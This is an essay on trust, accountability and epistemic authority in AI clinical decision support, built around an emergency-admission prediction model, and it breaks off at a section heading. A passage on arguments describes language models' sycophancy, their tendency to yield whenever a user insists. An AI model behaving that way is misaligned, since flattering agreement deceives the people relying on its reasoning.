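# Trust in AI Suggestions and Human Accountability for Decisions

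## What does it mean to trust a suggestion and to answer for a decision?

An AI decision support system is software that takes in data about a case and returns a suggestion, which is a belief or a course of action proposed to someone who still has to decide. Hospitals use such systems to estimate risks and propose diagnoses, and benefit offices and courts use others. Philosophers, lawyers and doctors disagree about how much a suggestion should count as evidence and who has to answer for what people do with it. Much of the disagreement depends on what "trust", "responsibility" and "accountability" mean. People use these words loosely in everyday speech, and a single case helps to distinguish them.

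A doctor in an emergency department has to decide whether to admit an 82-year-old man who came in short of breath or send him home. She has examined and treated him, and he is breathing more easily. She leans towards sending him home with an appointment for the next morning. Her screen shows a 71% probability of admission and, beneath it, the word "admit". Admitting him unnecessarily would take a bed that another patient needs, but if she sends him home and he is sicker than he looks, he may be alone when that becomes clear.

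The doctor and the patient are invented, but the software resembles a real model. Van Der Haas, Roskamp and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an AI Decision Support System for the Emergency Department*, built and tested one on the records of 154,347 visits to a Dutch hospital. It recalculates the probability of admission every ten minutes during the first three hours and classes the case as "admission" once the probability passes 50%. On the test records, doctors had admitted 78% of the patients whom the model marked for admission, and the model identified 73% of all those admitted. The team ran it only on past visits, so no doctor acted on the output. They judged the output against the order that clinicians had placed, so a "correct" output matches what doctors at that hospital did, which was not necessarily best for the patient. The inputs with the most influence were orders for blood tests,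 such as blood cultures. If a doctor orders cultures because she is worried and then sees "admit" on her screen, the suggestion may partly reflect her own worry.

Such forecasts are one of the main uses of AI in emergency departments, according to the review *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*.

### From output to outcome

Several steps lie between the number on the screen and what happens to the man, and the doctor has more power to intervene at some than at others.

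| Step | In the doctor's case | What she can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The model computes 71% | Correct a wrong entry in the record |
| Suggestion | 71% is above the threshold, so the screen shows "admit" | Ask who set the threshold, and why |
| Belief | She comes to think him too ill to go home | Examine him again and look for contrary evidence |
| Decision | She settles on admission | Ask what he wants; call a senior colleague |
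| Act | She places the order | Cancel it before he leaves the department |
| Outcome | He recovers, or comes to harm | Treat the harm, explain it and report it |

The step from output to suggestion is easy to overlook. "71%" is an estimate, and it became the advice "admit" because somebody chose 50% as the cut-off. With a cut-off of 80%, the same blood results would not have led to that advice. The doctor's decision can also differ from the doctor's belief. The doctor may think the patient is ill enough for a ward and still send him home, because the patient understands the risk and refuses to stay.

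How a clinician comes to believe a suggestion depends on what they thought beforehand. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a 2026 study of clinicians making treatment decisions with several kinds of AI information, found that when clinicians agreed with the information, it usually matched an assessment or plan they already had. One participant who had decided against giving fluids was somewhat reassured to see that most clinicians had done the same. Less often, a clinician who had no plan yet adopted the one on the screen. Clinicians may give the same treatment order in both cases, but only in the first have they formed a view that the suggestion could contradict.

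Timing therefore matters a good deal. For patients whom the Dutch model correctly marked for admission, it reached that label in a median of 20 minutes, while clinicians took a median of 131 minutes to decide on the patients they admitted. A suggestion that arrives so early will often reach a doctor who has no plan yet. Hanhart and Zohar (2026), in *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, regard this as a real change in medical work, because a doctor consults a colleague when in doubt, whereas the algorithm's conclusion arrives unasked in every case. Van Der Haas and colleagues also made the label "admission" final once the probability crossed the threshold, to imitate a clinical commitment. In live use, that rule would leave "admit" on the screen even if a reassuring blood result later lowered the probability below 50%.

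The hospital also chooses what the output can do without the doctor. So far she has had a reference suggestion, which she can consult but which doesn't settle the matter. If the software instead files the admission order after fifteen minutes unless she cancels it, the suggestion becomes a default. If she spends those minutes on a cardiac arrest two beds away, the man goes to a ward although she never decided that he should. In a fully automated decision, the output places the order directly, and no one considers this particular patient. Some medical systems already work without a doctor's review. Hanhart and Zohar describe one, IDx-DR, which the US Food and Drug Administration authorised in 2018 to read photographs of the retina and issue a referral decision. People still set the thresholds and decide which systems to buy, but they do so months in advance and for all patients at once.

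Some clinicians suspect that their responsibility depends on whether they must use a system and whether they can override it. Most of the physicians interviewed in India and Singapore for *Are physicians ready for precision antibiotic prescribing?* expected to be legally liable because they make the final decision. Others thought that the hospital should share the liability if it made the system mandatory. One senior resident thought that clinicians were responsible as long as the software had no "hard stop", a block that they cannot override. A consultant expected the physician to be liable whatever the system.

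### Reliance and trust

To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will perform well. The doctor relies on the model as she relies on the blood-pressure monitor. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier argued that trust also involves confidence in other people's good will towards us. After someone poisons food on a local shop's shelves, customers may still rely on the shop because they have nowhere else to buy food or because they expect the new guards to frighten poisoners off. They no longer trust, however, because they have lost that confidence.

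Baier's test is how a failure feels to the person who suffers it. Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours told the time by them. If he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. Those who trust, Baier wrote, "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* argues that later philosophers mostly overlooked being let down and treated every breach of trust as a betrayal. In a hospital, a doctor lets the man down if she forgets her promise to ring his daughter, but betrays him if she sends him home to improve her own figures.

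Good will is a weak basis for distinguishing trust from reliance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* recounts critics' objections that people trust strangers without presuming any good will in them, and that a confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will without trusting the victim. One solution, from Zac Cogley, is that the person who trusts believes the other *owes* them good will. This fits the hospital case, since a patient can trust a doctor without having an opinion on whether the doctor likes him. To trust someone, then, is to rely on them and also expect them to meet an obligation, so that their failure can count as a betrayal.

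The man trusts the doctor in this sense. Baier analyses such cases as entrusting, in which one person leaves something valuable in another's care and gives them some discretion over how to look after it. The man has left his health with the doctor, and her discretion includes how much weight to give the model's output. The doctor, in turn, relies on the model, a relation that Hanhart and Zohar distinguish from trust: "We rely on a bridge; we trust a colleague". If the output is wrong, she may be disappointed, but if she feels let down, it will be by people, perhaps a manufacturer that didn't disclose a known fault or a hospital that never checked the model.

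The same authors also use "trust" in a thinner sense, in which trusting an algorithm means relying on it while checking less on whatever makes it reliable. Trust in this sense is a kind of reliance and involves no obligation. Whether it could ever be appropriate to trust an AI system in the fuller sense remains disputed. *Trustworthy AI* argues against the betrayal account by pointing out that people ordinarily speak of trusting their cars.

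### Causing, answering, accounting and paying

Suppose the doctor follows the suggestion, and the man falls on his first night on the ward, on the way to an unfamiliar bathroom, and breaks his hip. Is she responsible? The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart told a story about a drunken sea captain to show how many meanings that word has, and the doctor's case raises similar issues. *Hart on Responsibility* lists four senses he distinguished: the duties of a role, causation, liability, and the capacity to be responsible at all.

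Her order is one cause of the fall, along with the model's output, the 50% threshold and whatever made the floor slippery. But causal responsibility settles little about blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. That person clearly helped cause the explosion, but it is doubtful that they are blameworthy for it. Likewise, the fact that software is one of the causes doesn't show whether it deserves blame.

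Angela Smith (2012) argues in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* that to be morally responsible for something is to be answerable for it, which means being open, in principle, to the demand to justify it. A person isn't answerable for her height, because nobody can sensibly demand that she justify it. Smith extends answerability beyond deliberate acts to most beliefs and to many things people fail to notice, because these also reflect what a person takes to be a reason. On Smith's account, the doctor is answerable for the order, for coming to believe that the man needed a bed, and perhaps for overlooking that he had been walking about unaided. The doctor can explain the order by saying that the screen showed "admit", but to justify it she has to add why that was a good reason to admit this man.

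Smith was replying to David Shoemaker, whose similarly titled *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) argued that responsibility comes in three distinct kinds. Besides answerability, he recognised attributability, which concerns what an act shows about someone's character, and accountability, which concerns their regard for others. Smith holds that answerability is the only kind, and that "accountability" is just the name for it when someone has broken an obligation to others. An institution doesn't have to settle this disagreement, because Smith's view already includes the point it most needs, that people can be answerable even when nobody is in a position to demand an answer. That is why she writes "in principle". For example, a doctor is fully answerable for night-time decisions that no one ever reviews or asks about.

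That night shift lacks accountability as Mark Bovens defines it in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Bovens, a scholar of public administration writing about the European Union, describes a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Suppose that after the fall, the head of the department calls the doctor to a review meeting. The doctor explains what she saw in the patient, what the screen showed and why she followed it. Her colleagues ask whether she had considered his risk of falling, and they reach a view. They might take no action, place her under supervision for a period, or refer her to the professional body.

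Each part of the definition excludes something that can be mistaken for accountability. If the hospital published a log of every suggestion and every doctor's response, it would be transparent, but Bovens treats transparency as only a prerequisite for accountability, since no particular forum has to examine the log. Asking doctors for their opinions before buying the software would be consultation, whereas accountability comes after the fact. Bovens also requires the possibility of consequences, though not punishment in every case, because without that possibility the doctor would only be supplying information. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" partly to include ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot impose formal penalties but often secure redress.

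The actor can also be an organisation, which matters for the steps between output and outcome. The doctor can explain her belief, her decision and her order, but not why the threshold is 50% if she had no part in choosing it. A forum that wants that explanation has to summon the hospital or the developer.

"Accountable" and "answerability" are each used in two senses that are easy to confuse. People praise a conscientious doctor as "accountable", meaning that the doctor has a virtue. Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, separates that use from the arrangement in which a forum can call someone to account. Writers on public institutions sometimes use "answerability" for one stage of that procedure. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* uses it for the step at which the actor gives reasons to the forum, while for Smith a person is answerable whether or not any forum exists.

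Liability is a legal duty to compensate or to bear a penalty. In medicine it usually rests on negligence, which Greenberg, in *What Does It Say About Me*, describes as causing harm by taking less care than you should have, as when a doctor prescribes a drug without finding out that her patient is allergic. Negligence can lead to civil liability and, to a more limited extent, criminal liability, for which the law often requires it to be very serious. If the doctor in the case ordered the admission without looking at the man's notes, a court might find her negligent. Someone who did nothing morally wrong can also be liable. In many legal systems, for example, an employer has to pay for harm that its staff negligently cause. The system's suggestion does not obviously reduce the doctor's duty of care. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* holds that when doctor and system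 disagree, the clinician must still ensure that the decision serves the patient's best interests and does not simply follow the model's statistical forecast.

### Two questions about one suggestion

*Ethical use of artificial intelligence to prevent sudden cardiac death* reports interviews in which some patients accepted an AI system's output as a second opinion. Others refused to, and one called it "just data", like the reading from a heart monitor. They disagreed about whether the output deserves a quasi-expert position, which means giving it the evidential weight of an expert's opinion without assuming that its source is a person who can answer for it.

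The patients in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* wanted physicians to remain responsible. "There has to be a physician behind it", one said. The physicians agreed, and pointed out that they do not control how the systems are designed or how they work. Who must answer for the decision, and does that have to be a person or institution able to revise the decision and bear its consequences?

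Answering one of these questions does not answer the other. Suppose the hospital automates admission for elderly patients with lung complaints, and the model is reliable for them. The 82-year-old man is rightly admitted and wants to know why he cannot go home. The nurse did not make the decision, the doctor never saw the order, and the hospital has assigned nobody to respond to him. If the admission harms him, his case may be what philosophers call a responsibility gap, a harm for which someone seems to deserve blame or owe an explanation, though nobody meets the usual conditions for either.

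A woman of 22 lies in the next cubicle, and in her case the doctor still decides. The screen shows "admit", and the doctor follows the suggestion, although the woman does not need the bed. In the Dutch evaluation, the model marked 684 patients aged 18 to 27 for admission, but doctors had admitted only 346 of them. Its accuracy in that age group was no better than if it had predicted that nobody would be admitted. The doctor signs the order, explains herself at the review meeting and accepts its judgement, so every element of Bovens's definition is present even though the suggestion was bad. Better data on young patients might have prevented that mistake, but it would not give the man of 82 anyone to ask.

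## What justifies taking an expert's word, and can an AI system's word have the same grounds?

A patient cannot check a diagnosis the way the doctor reached it, because he lacks the medical knowledge he relies on her for. Plato raised this difficulty in the *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from a pretender. The philosopher John Hardwig thought that a layperson's reliance on an expert must be blind. That blindness is less alarming if, as Tyler Burge and Richard Foley hold, people may believe what others tell them unless they have stronger reasons not to.

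Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thinks such an entitlement gives the hearer only limited help. Suppose you are in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby calls out the make and colour of each passing car. You have some reason to believe him until you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold. Seeing the blindfold gives you a defeater, which is information that removes or weakens the justification for a belief. The entitlement also does not help when two experts contradict each other. Nobody can sensibly believe both, so the hearer needs evidence about the speakers.

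Goldman defines an expert as someone with a substantial body of true beliefs about a subject and the skill to apply it to new questions. Knowing slightly more than a badly misinformed public is not enough. A novice choosing between two people who claim such knowledge can consider the arguments they offer, how many other experts agree with each, qualified judges' assessments of them (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

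The 82-year-old man's daughter is in this position if she hears the doctor say "home" and sees "admit" on the screen. The doctor can also compare the suggestion with her own opinion, as a scientist might when assessing a colleague. Goldman, following Philip Kitcher, calls this method calibration. But it works only on questions where she trusts her own opinion, and a suggestion is most useful to her where she doesn't. In those cases her position is closer to the daughter's than one would expect given her training.

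### What arguments show

An expert's argument can convince a novice directly if he can see that its premises are true and that they support the conclusion. Usually he can't, because the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only experts can tell whether they are true. He may still learn something from how the debate goes. If one expert offers a rebuttal to every piece of her opponent's evidence and the opponent doesn't do the same, the best explanation may be that she knows more. Goldman also considers quick, smooth replies a sign of mastery, but a much weaker one, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too.

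The Dutch admission model displays a number without an argument, while a chatbot can give as many fluent arguments as a user wants. Fluency is evidence of knowledge only if knowledge is the most likely explanation for it. In a language model it isn't, because the model produces equally fluent text whether or not the content is right. An essay in Scientific American warns that readers are primed to trust fluency. It also claims that these models cannot form beliefs or check their output against the world. This is far more contentious, but the warning holds even if the claim is false.

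Rebuttals are worth more, provided the doctor can check them. If she objects that the man has been walking about unaided, and the chatbot replies that he fell last month, she can look for the fall in his notes. If it is there, she has a reason of her own. If the chatbot instead cites five studies she has no time to read, she is back to judging how well it argues. Language models also have a particular weakness in such exchanges, a tendency to agree with the user, known as sycophancy. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (Bell, 2026), a thesis on how the theory of knowledge should treat AI systems, lists sycophancy among the features that bear on whether people may rely on them. If a chatbot gives way whenever the user insists, the result depends on how hard the doctor pushed, so she learns little about the patient from winning the argument.

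### Why several models may count as one witness

If the doctor consults three models and all of them output "admit", their agreement may add little support for that decision. Goldman warns that a guru and a thousand slavish followers count as only one opinion, and that a rumour becomes no more credible when a fourth person repeats it.

He shows this with probabilities. Let H be the claim that the man needs a bed, and let X and Y stand for the events that a first and a second source endorse H. On hearing from the first source alone, the doctor should revise her belief according to the ratio

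P(X given H) / P(X given not-H).

If both sources endorse H, she should multiply that ratio by a second one:

P(Y given X and H) / P(Y given X and not-H).

When Y follows X blindly, both terms in the second ratio are 1, so multiplying by it changes nothing. The ratio is also 1 if Y endorses what X endorses 80% of the time, provided Y does so equally often whether X is right or wrong. Y's agreement adds weight only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong, a condition Goldman calls partial conditional independence.

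A second model's agreement is stronger evidence when its errors are independent of the first's, as some invented figures show. Suppose half of a group of patients need a bed, and a model marks "admit" for 80% of those who do and 20% of those who don't. When it marks a patient "admit", the probability that the patient needs a bed rises from 50% to 80%. If a second model with the same accuracy and fully independent errors also marks the patient "admit", the probability rises to 94%. But suppose the second model, though equally accurate on its own, marks "admit" in 95% of the cases where the first does so correctly and 90% of the cases where the first does so wrongly. Its agreement then raises the probability only from 80% to about 81%.

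Models that learn from similar data can easily end up in the latter situation. If the hospitals behind both sets of records tended to admit old people who live alone, even when they were well, both models will learn to mark such people for admission, though neither has copied the other. Goldman made a version of this point in reply to John Pollock, who suggested that, without information to the contrary, we may treat one expert's opinion as irrelevant to whether another holds it. Goldman rejected this assumption because people who work in one field often take their views, directly or indirectly, from the same third party, as the two models do from their shared data.

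A hospital would have to measure how far two models' errors overlap by checking how often the second goes wrong on the patients where the first did. It can't work this out from their separate accuracy scores, as the invented models show. Nor can it fix the problem of overlapping errors by adding more models of the same sort. On Goldman's analysis, a small group of reliable and independent sources can outweigh a large group of dependent ones, so one geriatrician who has examined the man might reasonably count for more than five chatbots.

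The doctor's agreement with the screen needs the same scrutiny, because the Dutch model learned from the decisions of doctors at her kind of hospital, and its output for this patient depends partly on the tests she ordered. A full second opinion has to come from a source that either reaches its answer independently of her or really checks her reasoning. Goldman allows for both. A colleague could provide one by examining the man before hearing what she thinks, or by hearing her reasons, looking for what might defeat them and finding nothing.

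### Credentials and interests

Goldman sees a degree or licence as another form of agreement, because established experts certify trainees who have mastered the accepted methods and hold the accepted beliefs. A credential is therefore about as trustworthy as the profession that grants it. Goldman cites Robyn Dawes's critique of mental health practice as an example of a field with many credentials but doubtful expertise. Di Nucci (2025) adds in *Trusting Experts?* that formal qualifications are only evidence of expertise, and a person can be an expert without them.

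Some AI systems have something similar. The US Food and Drug Administration's authorisation of the retinal system IDx-DR is a judgement by people whose job is to appraise such products. It is narrower than a medical licence, because it covers a particular use of one product, while a licensed doctor is expected to deal with whatever problems patients bring. A language model's examination results are harder to interpret. When a person passes a medical examination, the examiners assume from long experience with people that she can also do related things they did not test, such as noticing that a patient is getting worse. For a language model, somebody has to establish separately that passing the examination goes with having those other abilities.

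Goldman also infers that people trained by proven experts probably have comparable knowledge. This inference is weaker for a model trained on thousands of doctors' decisions, because fitting a model to past decisions uses only the doctors' conclusions, while a good supervisor also corrects how a trainee reasons.

On experts' interests, Goldman reports a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. The developer of an AI system has fees to earn and a career to protect, even though the software does not, and whoever paid for the evaluation may have similar interests. A hospital short of beds also has an interest in where the threshold for "admit" is set. Di Nucci says that an expert "in pharma's pocket" has sold her expertise, and he suggests, as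 one explanation, that her advice no longer reliably follows the evidence. This explanation is useful for software too. A doctor should worry about whether commercial interests have moved the output away from the evidence, and she can't find that out from the software's lack of interests of its own.

Bias can also affect a whole field, and then agreement and credentials only hide it. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, claims that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices, and that their judgements under uncertainty have not proved significantly more accurate than those of novices or even than chance. If he is right about even some fields, an AI suggestion that falls short of an ideal expert's advice may still be as good as the advice of the experts people actually consult.

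### Track records

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the novice's best evidence. He argues that novices can sometimes check an answer they couldn't judge when it was given, because a question that only specialists can answer now may be one that anyone can answer later. Only a specialist can say now whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anybody there on the day can look up. A person who knows nothing about air conditioning can see that it works again after the repair. When someone is right again and again, a novice can infer that she has knowledge he lacks. Luck is a poor explanation if there were thousands of possible answers, but a better one for a yes-or-no question such as admission, where a short run of successes shows very little.

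A hospital can test a model on many thousands of old cases and count the errors, but hardly any doctors have a comparable score. Goldman observes that jurors cannot collect the records of expert witnesses either. For some questions, then, the evidence for trusting an AI system's suggestion may be better than the evidence for trusting a specialist's opinion.

This holds only if the right answer eventually becomes known, and with the 82-year-old man it may not. If he goes to a ward and recovers, nobody finds out how he would have done at home. The Dutch researchers scored their model against clinicians' own orders, so every disagreement counted as the model's mistake, and its record cannot show that it is better than the clinicians. To show that, the model would have to be scored against something else, such as whether people the doctors sent home came back seriously ill within a few days.

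Duede, who writes on deep learning in science, denies that a model's past performance alone can justify belief in its reliability. He concludes that the kind of justification scientists have for trusting instruments or experts doesn't carry over to these models.

Few patients could do any of these checks. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, argues that the public is not equipped to settle disagreements between experts, and Goldman himself calls his conclusions mixed. A busy doctor on a night shift is not much better placed. A hospital has more time and data, so it can compare the errors of rival models, find out who paid for a trial and check the results on its own patients. If it does this well and tells its staff what it found, much of the doctor's reason for believing the system's output is the word of colleagues who tested it, and she can judge those colleagues by the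 ordinary standards for testimony.

### From being better placed to having authority

Suppose the evidence is good, and the doctor concludes that the system is better placed to judge than she is. Should she defer to it? Joseph Raz gave an influential answer to this kind of question about political authority. He argued that an authority's directives are legitimate, roughly, when people will act better on the reasons they already have by following the directives than by deciding for themselves. For example, someone in a burning building wants to get out alive, and the fire chief knows more about fires, so he has a better chance of escaping if he does as she tells him.

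Linda Zagzebski extended the idea from action to belief. Christoph Jäger (2022) quotes her two conditions in *Epistemic Authority*, a survey of the debate that followed. Under the first, I should take someone as an authority when I conscientiously judge that believing what they believe or tell me is more likely to give me the truth than working it out myself. Under the second, I should do so when I conscientiously judge that a belief I take from them is more likely to survive my own careful reflection than one I work out myself.

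The doctor could satisfy the first condition with just a table of results for patients like hers. The second is harder to meet with a bare output. Suppose she accepts that the man is too ill to go home, and later reflects on everything she saw, including that he was breathing easily and walked to the toilet alone. Her belief has to survive that reflection, and only the system's track record supports it. A sufficiently good track record might be enough. Zagzebski also describes an authority as someone who does what I would do if I were more conscientious or better at getting the truth. A senior colleague fits that description because she would examine the same man more skilfully. The model does not, because it computes its 71% from the entries in his medical record instead of examining him.

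Both conditions concern whether to defer at all. Zagzebski also claims that the authority's verdict should replace one's own reasons, but a person can accept the conditions and reject that claim.

Authority over belief also differs from the power to give orders, even when one person, like the fire chief, has both. Jäger reports Benjamin McMyler's observation that you can obey someone without trusting her to command the right thing, but you cannot believe her without trusting her for the truth. Hospitals could easily confuse the two. A rule that staff must follow the screen gives the doctor a reason to place the order but no reason to think that the man is ill.

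Jäger defines a recognised epistemic authority relative to a person, a domain, a time and an epistemic good, such as true belief, knowledge or understanding. A is such an authority for S if and only if S correctly believes that A is in a substantially better position than S to acquire that good. In his fuller version, S must also correctly believe that, thanks to this better position, A is able and prepared to help S attain such goods.

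"Truly" excludes charlatans. If belief alone made an authority, an untested chatbot would become one as soon as enough people believed in it. "Substantially" excludes small advantages, as in Jäger's example of someone who is right 78% of the time consulting a source that is right 80% of the time. The reference to time allows for authorities that become unreliable. If a doctor who was sensible until today tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day, the patient should stop treating her as an authority.

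On this definition, authority is relative to the person consulting, which is its most useful feature for thinking about AI systems. A grandmother can be an authority for her grandchild on how fish breathe without being an expert on fish. An expert who is unable or unwilling to help anyone is not an authority in the fuller sense. A model that closely predicts what experienced emergency doctors decide might therefore be an authority for a doctor in her first week who wants to know what they would do, but not for a consultant, because nobody has shown that the model has any advantage over consultants. It would also be an authority for only one good, since the new doctor might come to hold more true beliefs about who gets a bed without understanding any better why.

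It is less clear whether software can be "prepared" to help. Jäger accepts that people attribute authority to theories, traditions and instruments, but he thinks the authority of people is arguably more fundamental because people created these things.

### Expert, authority or instrument?

Rico Hauswald takes the possibility of artificial epistemic authorities more seriously. According to Bell, Hauswald starts from deference and finds that people already defer to things other than human authorities, including some that have no beliefs or do not inform anyone by testimony. He therefore proposes an analysis of authority that can include AI systems as well as people.

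The usual definitions exclude AI systems. An authority is conventionally someone who can inform us by testimony because she knows more, and most philosophers think that testifying requires an intention to communicate. Bell presumes that present AI systems have no such intentions, but he would leave the definitions alone, arguing that widening the concept does little to help people decide when to believe an output. He proposes treating the system *as if* it were a human testifier when trying to answer a particular question, and relying on the comparison only where the two are alike in the respects that matter. That seems right for the doctor, since whether 71% deserves her attention can't depend on how philosophers define a word. Still, Hauswald's examples raise more than a question of definition, because they show that something can merit deference without having a mind.

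In *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, Freiman and Miller (2020) discuss "quasi-testimony", a compromise view that a device can assert or testify under some conditions, even though people and instruments differ in four relevant respects.

Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, rejects Hauswald's idea. One of his arguments is that whatever cannot take responsibility cannot be an epistemic authority, a claim about accountability more than about evidence. The word "bullshit" in such debates comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech produced without concern for whether it is true. Hauswald, in the title of a reply in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, asks why there shouldn't be *reliable* bullshit machines. The question is fair, since concern for the truth matters to a listener largely because people who have it tend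 to get things right. If tests show that a system gets a certain kind of question right, she has much, though not all, of what she wanted from that concern. A person who cares about the truth may also speak up when the tests no longer apply.

Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) use a more demanding idea of expertise in *Experts or Authorities?* and argue that AI systems are not experts at all. They rely on virtue epistemology, which ties knowledge and expertise to the knower's intellectual abilities. On their view, an expert must stand in the right relation to understanding, and AI systems do not. According to *New Publication*, a notice about the paper from the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine, AI systems can have at most "weak authority" in certain contexts. But when a person successfully makes a system her own, the two form a hybrid that can be both expert and authority.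 Trust and any duty to defer should then be directed at the hybrid.

This describes the patient's situation rather well, since he is dealing with a doctor using a model. It helps the doctor less, because she is part of the hybrid and has to decide what to do with the model. The account also depends heavily on the word "successfully". If she can't tell which patients the model works for and which it fails, she and the model together may do worse than she did alone.

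Another objection is that a doctor's authority comes from the scientific method behind medical practice. Medical researchers look for causes they can establish by experiment and observation, while AI systems find statistical associations. On this view, as long as medicine has no settled way to deal with that difference, the systems should remain tools under its authority, like the many others doctors use. The difference matters most when someone is choosing a treatment, because a doctor may not be able to improve an outcome by changing a factor that predicts it. It matters less for a plain forecast, and doctors have long used risk scores for those. Medical researchers could also test a system by their usual methods, with a trial in which some doctors see its suggestions and others don't. A system that did well would owe its standing to medical practice, much as a drug does.

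Di Nucci considers a simpler reason for refusal, that systems which help to read biopsies may not be experts because they support decisions rather than make them. But this would exclude too many people. A radiologist who reports on a scan is still an expert, even though she leaves the decision to operate to the surgeon. Di Nucci's remarks on opacity are more troubling. If a system's advice is consistently reliable, it seems that we ought to trust it even without understanding it. Yet in a setting such as policymaking, where others will contest the advice, an adviser is of little use if nobody can find out its reasons.

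Boisseau (2026) objects to comparing AI with human experts at all. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) reply that the comparison was meant to show only that AI can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They also suggest that AI may be a new kind of case, in which being a "scientific instrument" does not rule out being an "expert". The admission model illustrates how that could be so. People evaluate it as they would a blood-pressure monitor, by checking its outputs against a standard. But a monitor gives the doctor a fact from which she must still reach a judgement about the patient, whereas "admit" already has the form of a judgement. If she treats it purely as a reading, she may overlook that somebody chose the threshold behind it, and if she treats it purely as a colleague's opinion, she may assume that someone has seen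 the patient.

### What a quasi-expert position includes

An expert's opinion gives the hearer several entitlements, one of which is to treat it as evidence. An AI system's suggestion can deserve the same weight as evidence without giving the hearer all the other entitlements.

| What the hearer may do | With a human expert's opinion | With a suggestion in a quasi-expert position |
|---|---|---|
| Believe it without following the reasons | Yes, given grounds to think that the expert has good reasons | Yes, given grounds to think that such outputs are accurate for such cases |
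| Give it some credit before knowing anything about the source | Burge and Foley say so; others doubt it | No |
| Extend the credit to new kinds of question | Often, within the expert's field | Only as far as the tests reach |
| Count it as a further opinion | If it is at least partly independent | On the same condition, which similar models may fail |
| Refer challengers to the source | Yes | No, only to people who supplied, tested or installed the system |
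| Expect help in understanding the case | Often | Only where it comes with reasons that the hearer can check |

The first row is the core of the position, and Goldman's account of human experts contains most of the argument for it. He says that a novice who lacks the expert's reasons can still have his own reasons for thinking the expert's are good. With an AI suggestion, the doctor has reasons for thinking that the output is usually right about patients like this one, which is a slightly different claim. Critics who want reasons to be open to inspection think the difference is serious, but it does not prevent the output from being evidence.

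Refusing credit in advance is harder to defend, because Burge's principle covers anything intelligible that is "presented as true", and a chatbot's answer seems to qualify. But the usual support for the principle doesn't extend to machines. Foley bases his version partly on other people's similarity to oneself. Goldman, who is less attached to such principles, suggests that children learn early that speakers mostly talk about things they can see. A language model's sentence has no similar experience behind it, and it may look the same whether or not anything supports it. The doctor therefore needs evidence before she gives the suggestion weight, though she may use the hospital's if she has none herself.

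An expert usually knows roughly where her knowledge ends, so she can tell when a new kind of question falls outside it. A heart specialist who sees a rash will send the patient to someone else. The admission model, however, labelled patients in their twenties just as it did older patients, despite its poor record with the younger group. The hospital therefore has to decide which patients to rely on the model for, and the same system can hold a quasi-expert position for one patient but not for another.

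Jäger describes an idea of testimony on which a speaker who tells you something also implicitly assures you that you can take her word for it and refer anyone who disputes the claim to her. A suggestion comes with no such assurance. Inkeri Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, describes a similar difficulty in research, where philosophers largely agree that scientists need trust, and take trust to be possible only between agents who can be held accountable.

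Sparrow et al. (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief only where one or more people accept responsibility for them. They would therefore say that the quasi-expert position wrongly separates justification from responsibility. But if the company behind a well-tested model went bankrupt overnight, nobody there would answer questions about the model the next morning, while the software, the patients and the test results would be unchanged. If the model's forecasts would still be evidence, their weight as evidence does not depend on the company accepting responsibility for them. Sparrow et al. could reply that the hospital has taken on that responsibility by keeping the model switched on.

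## Is reliability enough, or must the reasons be open to inspection?

If a forecast still counts as evidence after the company behind it has gone, its weight must come from something other than the company. It might come from the reliability of the process that produces the forecasts, or from reasons for the particular forecast that somebody could examine and find good or bad. The doctor treating the 82-year-old man can see the 71%, but she can't follow the calculation that produced it from his record. Philosophers call this opacity, and they disagree about how much it matters.

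In 1979 Goldman proposed a theory of justified belief on which the reasons need not be open to inspection. His theory, process reliabilism, holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, and that a process is reliable if most of the beliefs it produces are true. The proportion must be well above half, though the theory doesn't set an exact figure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) gives perception, memory and good reasoning as reliable processes, and wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation as unreliable ones. A belief inferred from other beliefs is justified only if those beliefs are justified too. If a nurse carelessly types another patient's oxygen reading into the man's record, what the doctor concludes from the model's output isn't justified, even if the model is excellent.

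On this theory the believer doesn't have to know that the process is reliable. Laurence BonJour thought that was a mistake, and invented a clairvoyant called Norman to show why. Norman's power is perfectly reliable, but he has no evidence that he or anyone else has such a power. One day his power leads him to believe that the President is in New York. BonJour's intuition, which many philosophers share, is that Norman's belief is not justified. A doctor who followed a program that a stranger had installed overnight would be in much the same position, even if the program later proved reliable.

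One reply is that people judge a belief by whether the process behind it resembles those they already approve of. Clairvoyance doesn't, which explains why Norman looks unjustified. But this doesn't help a hospital decide what should qualify an AI system for approval.

### Computational reliabilism

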